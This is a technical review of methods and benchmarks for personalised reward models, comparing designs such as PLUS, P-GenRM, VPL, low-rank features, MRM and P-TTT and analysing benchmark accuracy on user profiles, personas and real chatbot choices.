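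Joint training made a large difference to PLUS's accuracy. On the two-quality test, PLUS reached 69.4%, about the same as a model given the user's true preference. With an untrained summariser, accuracy was 59.9%. Summaries by GPT-4o did no better (59.3%), even with a larger reward model trained to read them. On the four-quality test, PLUS reached 62.1%, well below the 70.6% reached with the true preference. On the Pets test with birds and rabbits, it reached 93.7%.

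PLUS doesn't need labelled choices from a new user. When the team gave it conversations without any record of which answers the user had preferred, its accuracy on the two-quality test was still 68.3%. However, its training process has two components, and the team says it can be sensitive to settings such as learning rates. Results on real people are more modest. PLUS scored 62.9% on PRISM users whose other conversations were in the training data, against 59.8% for a pooled model, and it did poorly on users who weren't in that data. Wang and colleagues got only 51.8% from PLUS on their own version of the two-quality test, so its advantage may depend heavily on the set-up.

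### A judge that writes its own scoring rules

A user's preferences can change with the prompt, which a single summary does not capture. The same person may want a brisk list of songs and a careful discussion of free will. P-GenRM, a generative reward model from Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, writes a new persona for every prompt. Its input is the prompt, the candidate answers, three of the user's past preference pairs and any preferences the user has stated. It describes the user in relation to the prompt, lists weighted criteria, and then scores each answer on them. In one example, the criteria for a music request include creativity and give helpfulness 30 points. For the same user's question about moral responsibility, the criteria omit creativity and give philosophical engagement 15 points.

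Training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluations that o3 wrote and that the team had filtered. It then trains by reinforcement learning, without the user's stated preferences in its input. The reward is

R = 0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × correct

where "correct" is 1 if the chosen answer gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. "Coverage" is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects the preferences the user has stated. If the user hasn't stated any, the team uses preferences that a language model inferred from the user's history. The model thus practises inferring what people would have said they wanted. In the last stage it trains on increasingly hard pairs, with only the "correct" part of the reward. On the Chatbot Arena part of the benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 56.4% to 66.8% after imitation, 71.1% after reinforcement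 learning and 72.7% after the hard pairs. A pooled scalar model of the same size scored 67.2%. On PRISM the final figures were 65.3% and 63.3%.

P-GenRM can also borrow from similar users. Before deployment, the team converts the personas it has inferred into vectors, sorts them into 50 clusters and adjusts each cluster's centre so that it helps predict its members' choices. For a new prompt, P-GenRM finds the cluster nearest to the current user and picks the n most similar users in it. It then scores the answers using their histories as well as the user's own. The final score is

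score = (average of m evaluations for this user) + (average of n evaluations for similar users)

Because the two averages count equally, the neighbours' evaluations can outweigh the user's own. If the user's evaluations average 7 for answer A and 6 for answer B, but the neighbours' average 5 for A and 7 for B, then B has the higher total, 13 to 12.

With 16 evaluations for the user and 8 for neighbours, accuracy rose to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. Most of this gain seems to come from averaging, since spending 32 evaluations on the user alone gave 75.6% and 67.7%, and these differences are well within the margin of error. Eight neighbours without the user's own evaluations gave only 66.9% and 57.7%, and raising the number of neighbours from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy by more than three points on each dataset. Borrowing from neighbours therefore reduces computation somewhat, but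 the results don't show that similar users add much to the user's own history.

The model needs no training for a new user, only three of that user's labelled choices. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one labelled choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Scoring the whole Chatbot Arena test set took 14 minutes on eight A100 chips, or 23 minutes with the extra evaluations.

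Zhang and colleagues also tested how well reward models handle new users on another dataset, LaMP-QA. The reward models ranked six language models in each of three subject areas, and the team compared these rankings with a reference ranking from three stronger models. The average correlation was 0.638 for P-GenRM and 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. With six items, the smallest possible change in this correlation is 0.057, which comes from swapping two neighbouring places in one ranking. That swap changes the average over three areas by 0.019, which is the whole difference between P-GenRM and Qwen3-235B.

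### Vectors, prototypes and shared features

Designs that include a user's profile or history in the language model's input have to run the model again for every user. A reward model can instead represent the user's preferences with a few numbers. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the common structure, in which many users' choices determine a large set of shared parameters and each person's own choices then determine a small set of personal ones.

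*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* introduced VPL, which represents the user as a vector. An encoder reads a few of the user's labelled pairs and outputs a probability distribution over possible vectors, which is wider when the pairs leave more uncertainty about the user's preferences. The reward model takes a vector z from this distribution and computes r(x, y, z). The encoder and reward model are trained together using the usual reward-model loss on the user's other choices, plus a penalty for moving the distribution far from a standard prior. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual users.

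VPL needs a few labelled choices from a new user and one run of the encoder. It can also select the comparisons that would be most informative about the user. Its number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of users. But the vector has to compress everything the choices reveal, and people can't interpret it. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, with a vector of 512 numbers, VPL scored 100% on Pets but only 58.4% on the two-quality test, where a pooled model scored 58.1%. On birds and rabbits it scored 44.8%, no better than guessing.

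PAL, short for Pluralistic Alignment Framework, represents each user as a weighted average of a small number of typical sets of preferences, or prototypes, for example 70% of one and 30% of another. It learns the prototypes as points in a space that also contains the answers, so an answer can score higher the closer it lies to the user's point. Once the prototypes are fixed, PAL only has to estimate a new user's percentages from their choices. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, PAL matched much larger reward models with little data per user. But because a weighted average always lies between the prototypes, PAL can't represent someone whose tastes are more extreme than all of them.

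Low-rank designs apply a similar idea to the score itself. The reward model computes K features of each answer, φ₁ to φ_K, which are the same for everyone. Each user u has K weights, and the score is

r(x, y, u) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

Suppose K is 2. Answer A has features (1.0, 0.2) and answer B has features (0.3, 0.9). One user has weights (0.9, 0.1) and another has weights (0.2, 0.8).

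| | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with weights (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 64% |
| User with weights (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78 | 40% |

The answers have the same features for both users, but the users get opposite rankings. In the split into g, b and h, A leads B by 0.07 on average across these two users. The personal part h adds 0.49 to that lead for one user and subtracts 0.49 from it for the other.

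The name "low-rank" comes from linear algebra. The gaps between the two scores in each preference pair can be put in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. If the formula is right, this table has rank at most K, so K numbers per user and K per pair are enough to fill it in. Film recommendation services have long used the same method to predict a viewer's ratings from those of other viewers.

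LoRe and PReF both use this formula. Rezk and colleagues describe PReF as collaborative filtering, the recommendation method just mentioned. They say that LoRe learns the features and the user weights together, and that each user's score is a convex combination of the features, which means the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, as in the table. So if answer A beats answer B on every feature, LoRe can't represent a user who prefers B. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, from Google DeepMind, also scores answers by shared features with personal weights.

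Fitting a new user is ordinary logistic regression with K unknowns. In the example, the gap between A and B is 0.7 × (w₁ − w₂), so a user who picks A probably has w₁ > w₂, but one choice isn't enough to determine either weight precisely. The user's choices between further pairs with different features narrow the weights down. Once the language model has computed an answer's features, scoring it for each additional user takes only K multiplications. The difficulty is getting enough choices from each user. In tests reported in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), LoRe's accuracy for new users improved noticeably only when those users had supplied more examples.

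### Weights that change for each user

The most direct way to personalise a reward model is to train a separate model, or at least a separate scoring head, for each user. This can capture any taste the network can express, but it needs far more data than most people supply. A scoring head that takes a vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights. With 20 preference pairs, it can almost always fit every choice perfectly, even if the user chose at random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the user's next choice. The developer must also train and store a model or head for each user.

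Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), the method of Cai and colleagues, reduces the number of personal weights and chooses where they start. It uses the low-rank formula with two features, which it computes from the internal vectors of an existing reward model. Every user begins with the same weights w₀, and a single training step on that user's choices moves them. The method learns w₀ by rehearsing this situation:

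1. Split a training user's choices into a small set for adapting (10%) and a large set for testing (90%).
2. Start from w₀ and take one training step on the small set.
3. Measure the loss on the large set with the adapted weights.
4. Change w₀ and the shared features so that this loss after adaptation would have been lower.

The features in the table show why the starting weights matter. With weights (0.5, 0.5), A and B both score 0.60. If a new user picks B, a training step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to (0.15, 0.85), and the model then gives a 62% chance that the user prefers B to A. Starting from (0.9, 0.1), the same step moves the weights to about (0.45, 0.55), and the chance is only 52%. MRM looks for the starting weights from which such steps work best across users.

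It also gives more weight to users whose preferences it predicts badly. In step 4, it multiplies each user's loss L by 1 / (1 + exp(−(L − τ)/γ)), where τ is the median loss in the batch and γ is 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets a weight of 0.27.

MRM scored 65.3% on PRISM and 69.6% on summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 64.4% and 67.8% for a pooled model. Part of the difference comes from a newer underlying reward model. With the older one, which most competing methods used, MRM scored 64.9% and 68.8%. Learning the starting point was the most useful component. Without it, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%.

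Cai and colleagues found that adding a second feature helped slightly and that adding more made little difference. With a single feature, a positive weight changes only the scale of a user's scores, so a one-feature model is close to a pooled model. The slight improvement from the second feature suggests that MRM found little personal variation in these data. MRM's advantage is that adding a new user requires only one training step and two stored numbers.

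P-TTT, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes part of the network itself, but without the usual training process. In every sixth layer it treats one existing matrix W as "fast weights", which start from the same values for everyone and change with each of the user's past choices. The model reads the chosen and the rejected answer separately. At the last token of each, it records the vector that W is about to multiply, k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. Then it updates the matrix:

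W ← W + η d (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η is a step size, 0.5 in the experiments, and d is a direction the model computes from the weights of its scoring head. Since the scoring head turns the final vector into a score, d carries information about which direction raises the score.

When the model later reads a new answer with vector k, the updates change the output of W by

η d × [(k₁⁺ − k₁⁻)·k + (k₂⁺ − k₂⁻)·k + …]

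with one term for each past pair. A term is positive if the new answer resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one. For example, let k⁺ be (1, 0) and k⁻ be (0, 1). A new answer with vector (0.8, 0.1) gives a term of 0.7, so the output moves 0.35 along d, which should raise the score. An answer with vector (0.2, 0.9) gives −0.7 and moves equally far the other way. Swapping the labels on the past pairs reverses every term. Wang and colleagues proved, for a network with one such layer, that the effect on the gap between two new answers then reverses exactly.

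The rule needs no search for the best weights, because it is already the gradient of a simple objective. The shared parts of the network still have to be trained in advance, with the Bradley-Terry loss on many users' choices, to produce vectors whose similarity predicts preference. The updates add up without limit. Ten near-identical choices move W ten times as far as one, so a user with a long history could get much wider score gaps than a user with a short one.

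With a model of half a billion parameters, P-TTT scored 75.4% on the two-quality test, compared with 69.6% for MRM and 49.9% for a pooled model. On the four-quality test, P-TTT scored 64.0%, MRM 59.4% and the pooled model 58.4%. On PersonalLLM, which uses combinations of existing reward models to simulate users, they scored 61.3%, 58.2% and 48.8% respectively. The users in all three tests are simulated and choose by fixed rules, which suits a method that treats every past choice as an accurate sign of what the user prefers. P-TTT was also 6 to 10 times as fast as training the model for each user, and 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the past pairs in the prompt, because it doesn't need the pairs after it has updated W.

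### Which designs can read a profile?

Most of these methods can't directly use a sentence such as "I'm a nurse and I like short answers". The table shows what each method needs from a new user after training.

| Design | What a new user supplies | What becomes personal | Reads an explicit profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | A profile | Input text | Yes |
| Past pairs in the prompt | Labelled choices | Input text | Only if the developer adds one |
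| SynthesizeMe | Labelled choices | Persona and examples | No, it writes its own |
| PLUS | Conversations, with or without labels | Summary | Yes, as text for the summariser |
| P-GenRM | Three labelled choices, and stated preferences if there are any | Persona and scoring rules | Yes, alongside the choices |
| VPL | Labelled choices | Vector | No |
| PAL | Labelled choices | Shares of each prototype | No |
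| LoRe, PReF, reward features | Labelled choices | Feature weights | No |
| MRM | Labelled choices | Two feature weights | No |
| P-TTT | Labelled choices | Some of the network's matrices | No |

In the low-rank designs, nobody can look at a profile and set w₁ to 0.9, because the learned features have no names and φ₁ needn't correspond to brevity or anything else a person would mention. Training fixes only the total score, and many different sets of features and weights produce the same totals. For instance, doubling φ₁ and halving every user's w₁ changes no score. A developer could train another model to predict the weights from profiles, but would first need both weights and profiles for some people. Designs can also be combined, since the underlying reward model usually reads text. For example, a developer could add a profile to the prompt of a model that uses P-TTT, or have a separate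 planner turn the profile into a rubric.

Designs that read profiles still need labelled choices for training, except for judges that rely on what a language model already knows. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) avoid the need for these labels by training on text that users wrote. Their ranker, a small network of 1 to 30 million parameters, scores a candidate answer using vectors that the policy has already computed for the request, the user's profile or history, and the answer itself. In training, it learns to predict how closely each candidate overlaps with the text the user wrote for that request. The team rescales these targets so that every set of candidates has the same mean, which removes any shift that affects all of a user's answers equally.

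For a new user, the ranker needs only a profile or a history, and it scores answers in about one ten-thousandth of the time a full-size reward model takes. Measured by overlap, it picked better answers than four general reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on all nine datasets in the study. Overlap is a good measure for tasks such as drafting a product review in the user's own style, but it fits questions less well, because people don't usually want a chatbot's answer to sound like something they would have written themselves.

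## Do existing reward models pick the answer that suits a stated profile?

To use a profile, a reward model has to infer what this user wants from an answer to this question, and then judge which answer provides it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, show how the errors in these two steps combine. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers for a user who wants c. Let Δ̂(c) be the score gap that the reward model gives when its input states c, and Δ̂(ĉ) the gap it gives when it relies on a guess ĉ. Then

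|Δ − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The right-hand side adds the judging error to the error from a wrong guess. Suppose the true gap is 2.0 in favour of a plain-language answer. The reward model computes a gap of 1.5 when given the instruction "use plain language", but −0.5 when given only the user's profile, because it guesses that the user wants technical detail. The judging error is 0.5 and the error from the wrong guess is 2.0, so the model picks the wrong answer even though it can judge plain language fairly well.

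Researchers can tell the two problems apart by varying how directly the input states what the user wants.

### Criteria, scenarios and profiles

Pitis and colleagues built preference pairs in which the better answer depends only on the criterion given as context. In one example, the prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza trade. The first should win if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second should win if it is the effect on the food industry. Each pair appears once under each criterion, so a model that ignores the criterion gets exactly half right.

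The team then made the context less direct. In the "scenario" version, the input describes a situation, such as a high-school student writing a project for a nutrition class. For a third version, they invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the same answers on behalf of each user. The table shows pairwise accuracy.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
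|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| Mistral reward model after training on contexts | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 80.3% |

The two scalar reward models at the top followed an explicit criterion well, though they had never trained on pairs like these. Every model did worse as the context became more general. The model in the last row had trained on about 34,000 examples, including the same kinds of criteria and scenarios as the test, but matched only 80% of the profile labels.

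Some of that last drop probably comes from the labels. People agreed with 97% of a sample of the criterion labels and 95% of the scenario labels, but GPT-4 Turbo alone supplied the profile labels. When it scored the answers one at a time, it reproduced fewer than three quarters of its own choices.

The profile experiment also shows that a reward model's defaults can suit one user much better than another. With no profile in its input, the context-trained model agreed with 78% of the labels for one of the five users and 31% for another. Adding the profiles raised these figures to 92% and 82%. A pooled model would have served the first user fairly well, but the opposite of its choices would have suited the second user better.

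Models sometimes disregard context. In a harsher test, Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate poor answers higher, which should reverse most verdicts. On one set of pairs, Llama 3 Instruct with 8 billion parameters still favoured the originally better answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.3% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo did so only 30.9% of the time, and the context-trained model 29.3%. This is an extreme case, because an instruction to prefer bad answers contradicts a reward model's training. But a profile can also ask for something that most raters would mark down, such as a very short answer to a complicated question.

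These models date from 2024 or earlier. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 set-ups with newer models on requests that include the user's needs. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four answers that differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. Each answer comes with a prompt for which it should be the best choice. In an item about armed robbery, for example, one prompt comes from someone who needs a precise definition for legal documents, and another from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. The prompts describe a need without naming a style, so the reward model has to infer the style.

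Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, had the best pairwise accuracy, 70.0%. A Qwen3 judge with 235 billion parameters, which ranked all four answers at once, scored 69.8%. The judge put the right answer first 49.3% of the time, the highest rate in the study, compared with 25% for guessing. If mistakes in comparing the right answer with each of the other three were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 70% would put the right answer first 34% of the time. The mistakes must therefore cluster on certain prompts, which fits a model that sometimes gets the user's need right and sometimes misses it entirely.

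Zhou and Li also rephrased every prompt twice. Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked the four answers the same way under all three wordings in 58% of cases, and the Qwen3 judge did so in 16%. The judge saw the answers in random order, which may explain some of the changes. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. The benchmark covers only style, so it doesn't measure how well the tested models would deal with a user's knowledge or circumstances.

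### Pairs built from users' rubrics

Personalized RewardBench, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, deals with content as well as style. It draws on LaMP-QA, a collection of questions from real users together with their earlier posts. Each question has a rubric based on needs that the user stated. The team built the pairs as follows:

1. For each question, a search model retrieved the ten earlier posts that seemed most relevant. These form the user profile.
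2. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen answer with the question, the profile and the rubric in its input.
3. The same model wrote the rejected answer, with instructions to avoid what the rubric asks for.
4. Five annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance, helpfulness and fit with the rubric. If they found fault with an answer, the model rewrote it using their comments. This affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second.

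The result is 2,830 pairs, each from a different user: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture. In one of the society and culture questions, the user has a problem at work, and the rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer encourages a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the rejected answer focuses on narrow technical matters.

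Ma and colleagues tested 17 off-the-shelf reward models and judges. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any domain, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74% depending on the domain, and GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. InternLM2-7B, a much smaller scalar reward model, scored between 66% and 75%.

None of the reward models saw the user profile in this test. Ma and colleagues left it out because ordinary reward models never see one in training. The scores therefore show how often a reward model prefers the answer that suits the user when it has no information about that user. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation, but the scores don't show whether any model can use a profile. They may still help a developer decide which reward model to train a policy with, as Ma and colleagues argue.

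A model can score above 50% on Personalized RewardBench without seeing the profile. Each question has one user and one winner, so anything that chosen answers tend to have in common, including ordinary quality, can raise the model's score. In the pineapple pairs, by contrast, each answer wins once, so a model that ignores the context can't do better than 50%.

The annotators' ratings suggest that quality did differ:

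| Average rating (1 to 5) | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94 to 4.99 | 4.55 to 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97 to 4.99 | 4.50 to 4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 to 4.97 | 4.30 to 4.55 |
| Fit with the user's rubric | 4.84 to 4.93 | 1.44 to 1.49 |

The ranges cover the three domains. The largest gap in helpfulness was on society questions, at 4.97 against 4.30. Both sets of answers are high in quality, as Ma and colleagues say, and they differ most in how well they fit the rubric. But a small, consistent difference in quality is enough for a reward model to rank one answer above the other. The annotators also knew each user's rubric, so they may have rated an answer as less helpful because it missed what the user asked for. The ratings don't distinguish that effect from a real difference in general quality.

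Writing style also helps predict which answer was chosen. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell chosen from rejected answers without using their content. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and another used five measures such as answer length and average sentence length. Both were right 61% to 65% of the time. The team then had another language model reword every answer, and the accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by no more than about two points. This is good evidence that the reward models weren't relying on particular phrases, but general quality could still have influenced them, because a reworded answer keeps its substance.

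### What happens when the profile goes in

When Ma and colleagues added the ten earlier posts to the input, average accuracy fell for each family of models. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between this input and the models' training, though old posts are also weak evidence of what a user wants from a new answer.

The team's remedy was a planner, a language model that turns the profile into a rubric. It trained on LaMP-QA's separate training questions, about 24,000 in all, by learning to reproduce each user's true rubric from the question and the user's earlier posts. For a test question, the planner first writes a predicted rubric R̃, and the reward model then scores each answer as

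s = r(q, R̃, y)

where q is the question and y the answer. Accuracy recovered to the level without a profile and often went above it. This supports the idea that off-the-shelf reward models handle a list of requirements better than a history. It is weaker evidence that the history itself helped. A planner that read only the question could also list sensible requirements, and the comparison included no such planner.

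A model given the true rubric can nearly always pick the right answer. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 97.8% of the arts pairs, 99.1% of the lifestyle pairs and 98.6% of the society pairs. It had also written the answers, so it might have had an advantage in recognising them. However, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older model from another company, scored the chosen answer higher in 2,759 of the 2,830 pairs (97.5%) when it had the true rubric. The task is also easy because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen answers from the same rubric. On arts questions, for instance, chosen answers shared nearly 1.8 times as much vocabulary with the rubric as rejected ones did.

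In the inequality above, the judging error is small for these pairs, and most of the difficulty lies in inferring the rubric. The gap of more than 20 points between the best score without a profile and the score with the true rubric is better seen as an upper limit on what personalisation could gain. Ma and colleagues treat it as room for personalisation, but some of a user's requirements may not be predictable from ten old posts by any method, because the user had never mentioned them.

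### Training on a persona summary

To remove the mismatch between training and use, Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model on the Chatbot Arena part of PersonalRewardBench, with and without a persona summary that a language model wrote from each user's past questions. They then tested the models on Personalized RewardBench. The table gives the average change in accuracy from adding the summary, in percentage points, and how many of the three domains had a rise in accuracy.

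| Method | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | −1.9 (0 of 3) | +1.9 (3 of 3) |
| GPO | +2.1 (2 of 3) | +1.0 (3 of 3) |
| VPL | +1.4 (3 of 3) | +2.4 (2 of 3) |
| PAL | −5.9 (0 of 3) | +5.5 (3 of 3) |
| SynthesizeMe | −2.2 (0 of 3) | −0.3 (1 of 3) |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases, by 2.1 points on average. With the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose in only 5 of 15 cases and fell by 1.3 points on average. PAL accounts for much of both results. On the larger model, it scored about 50% without the summary, no better than guessing, and between 52% and 57% with it. In every domain, the most accurate trained model was the smaller Bradley-Terry model without a summary, at 69% to 71%.

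Ma and colleagues suggest that the summary helps when the underlying model leaves room for improvement. That fits the standard Bradley-Terry models, where the smaller network was already about 10 points more accurate than the larger one, but not PAL, which started below 62% on the smaller network and still lost accuracy. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points, so many of the individual changes could be noise.

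The comparison is also imperfect because the "without" versions of the Bradley-Terry models and SynthesizeMe still received some profile-style context about the user. The experiment measured the effect of adding a summary to that context, and if the two overlap, a small effect is to be expected. GPO (Group Preference Optimization) provides a better comparison because its "without" version received only the question and the answers. With the summary, it improved in five of six cases, by 1.5 points on average. This suggests that the summary has a small benefit, at least for one method.

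### Explicit personas

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave each model a written persona so that it had to infer as little as possible about the user. They expanded 20 real user profiles into a larger set of invented people, with details such as occupation, personality, diet, shopping and travel habits, and used 200 of them for the benchmark. Of its 8,298 cases, 4,457 are "specific", with questions that a language model wrote to fit the persona's life, and 3,841 are "general", with open-ended questions from chatbot logs matched to a suitable persona.

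For each question, a language model wrote one answer using the relevant parts of the persona, one with 80% of the persona hidden, and one with no persona. Nine people read the persona, put themselves in that person's place and picked the best answer, so the labels record what the raters thought an invented person would want. Easy cases paired the chosen answer with a more generic or less suitable one. For the harder cases, language models rewrote the answers to make them more or less personal, and the same nine people compared the new versions. A case counted as medium if they agreed strongly and hard if they agreed only moderately.

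Seven scalar reward models read the persona together with the question. The best of them, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 76.1% on specific questions and 82.3% on general ones. GPT-4.1 scored 77.2% and 83.2%. On this basis, Tao and colleagues conclude that reward models do well on general questions but fall behind chat models on specific ones. The averages by difficulty show where they fall behind:

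| Specific questions | Seven reward models | Ten chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76.6% | 88.9% |
| Medium | 71.3% | 73.7% |
| Hard | 66.2% | 66.9% |

Chat models' advantage over reward models came almost entirely from the easy cases, which mostly paired a personalised answer with a generic one. Reward models often preferred the generic answer. In the hard cases, where both answers were usually personalised to some degree, chat models had almost no advantage. One reward model, ArmoRM, scored 54.2% on the easy specific cases and 82.9% on the easy general ones, so its difficulty was with the specific questions rather than with all easy pairs.

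However, a high score on the easy cases might mean either that a model picks answers that suit the persona or that it favours verbose answers. Tao and colleagues used another reward model to rate every answer for verbosity, and the right answer was the more verbose one in 84% of the easy specific cases. Always picking the more verbose answer would have beaten six of the seven reward models. On hard cases, the more verbose answer was right 61% of the time.

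Training on persona data can raise a reward model's score without showing that the model uses the persona. Tao and colleagues made 10,000 preference pairs by having GPT-4o-mini answer questions with and without a persona, always marking the answer written with the persona as chosen. They then trained small reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary preference data. On easy specific cases, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters scored 33.6%, well below chance, when trained on the ordinary data alone, and 85.9% when the persona pairs were added. On hard cases, its score rose only from 54.7% to 57.1%. The training pairs contained no answers written for the wrong persona, so the model could succeed by learning to prefer answers that look personal, whoever they are for. Only a swap test would show whether it had learned this or had learned to use the persona.

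A similar problem may limit judges that choose among many personalised answers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* used SynthesizeMe's judge to pick the candidate closest to what the user had actually written, from candidates all generated with the user's profile in the prompt. The judge achieved 1% to 2% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought, and it did no better with the persona than without it. Closeness was measured by overlap with the user's own text, and a judge of quality wouldn't necessarily favour answers with more overlap. Still, the result suggests that spotting personalised answers and ranking them are different skills.

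Tao and colleagues also compared the written persona with the user's "memories", pieces of online content that matched the persona's interests. A search step retrieved the memories most relevant to each question. The chat and reasoning models in this comparison did best with the persona, and did about as well with memories as with no user information. In one failure, a user from the cold northeast of China asked what to eat to recover after skiing, and the search returned material about a fat-loss diet but nothing about where the user lived. The persona had an advantage because the raters had seen it when they chose the answers. Even so, the result agrees with Personalized RewardBench, where raw history did not help until the planner turned it into requirements.

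### Newer judges and real choices

Tests with invented personas and rubric-based answers don't show how well a judge can predict what users actually pick. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UXBench Pro* on 800 pairs of answers from the logs of a large Chinese chatbot, with several models from 2026 as judges. In some pairs, the user had chosen between two answers shown together. In others, the user had asked for a new answer, and the team assumed that the later one was better. That assumption is doubtful for users who just wanted another version.

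The profiles have seven parts: how often the user gives likes and dislikes, age group, price range of the user's device, how heavily they use the chatbot, life stage, type of region, and education. A typical profile describes a well-educated working adult in a big city who uses AI often, owns an expensive device and tends to be critical. The 800 pairs fall into four groups of 200, according to whether the better answer recognised the user's current state, inferred an underlying need, matched the user's preferred style or respected a long-term preference.

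| Judge | Accuracy without profile | Accuracy with profile | Change on style pairs | Average change on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | 76.9% | 81.9% | +14.0 | +2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 61.8% | 67.1% | +16.0 | +1.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65.3% | 66.9% | +13.0 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.3% | 65.9% | +9.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | 64.6% | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 62.3% | +8.5 | −0.2 |

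The profile raised overall accuracy for 17 of the 18 general-purpose models, though usually by only a few points. Nearly all of the gain came from the style pairs, where accuracy rose for every judge, by 10.7 points on average. Accuracy fell slightly on average on the pairs about current state and underlying need. The profiles contain nothing about the current conversation, so there is little reason to expect them to help on those pairs, and they may also distract a judge from the dialogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the one general-purpose model that didn't improve overall, gained 15 points on style and lost 11.5 on underlying needs.

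The style result is surprising, since Ryan and colleagues found that demographic details hardly helped their judges. Hong and colleagues' profiles include habits as well as demographics, which may explain part of the difference. The starting points also differ. Without a profile, the general-purpose judges averaged only 53.6% on style pairs, which left plenty of room to improve.

The trained reward model was generative, built on Tencent's Hunyuan-3 and trained on cases where users had asked for a second answer. Even without a profile, it was more accurate than every general-purpose judge that had one. Some of this lead may come from its training data, which resemble the test. The generative form also mattered, since a scalar model with the same base and the same kind of training data scored 59.5%, about 17 points below the generative model.

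Ten human annotators matched the users' choices 82.7% of the time, and Hong and colleagues present the trained model's 81.9% as close to human level. But according to their description of the review process, the annotators saw the conversation and the answers but not the user's profile. On the style pairs, the annotators were still right 80.7% of the time, while the trained model scored 62.0% without the profile and 76.0% with it. The profile may therefore have made up for something the model missed in the conversation, rather than supplying a fact found only in the profile.

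More reasoning doesn't reliably help models pick the answer that suits a profile. Hong and colleagues ran four judges at low and high reasoning effort. With the profile in the input, higher effort raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy from 59.4% to 64.0%, but lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Hunyuan-3 by about three to four points each. In PersonaFeedback, the reasoning model o3-mini and the chat model GPT-4.1 had almost the same overall accuracy, 79.9% and 80.0%.

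People's explanations of their own choices may be more informative than a general profile. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either answer or neither. The annotators then watched replays of their work and explained their decisions aloud. A language-model judge read one to eight of a person's earlier judgements and predicted that person's verdict on new pairs. Across four models from 2024 and 2025, adding the explanations raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on judgements of which answer was less harmful, and from 50.1% to 53.7% on judgements of which was more helpful. Adding records of what the person had clicked on and read lowered accuracy in both tasks.

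The best single set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained judgements, predicted 58.1% of the harmlessness verdicts, compared with 48.2% for the same model with no information about the person. However, some annotators chose "neither" far more often than others, and a rule that always predicts a person's most common verdict, without reading the answers, did about as well as the judges did on average.

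## Does the verdict change when the user information is falsified?

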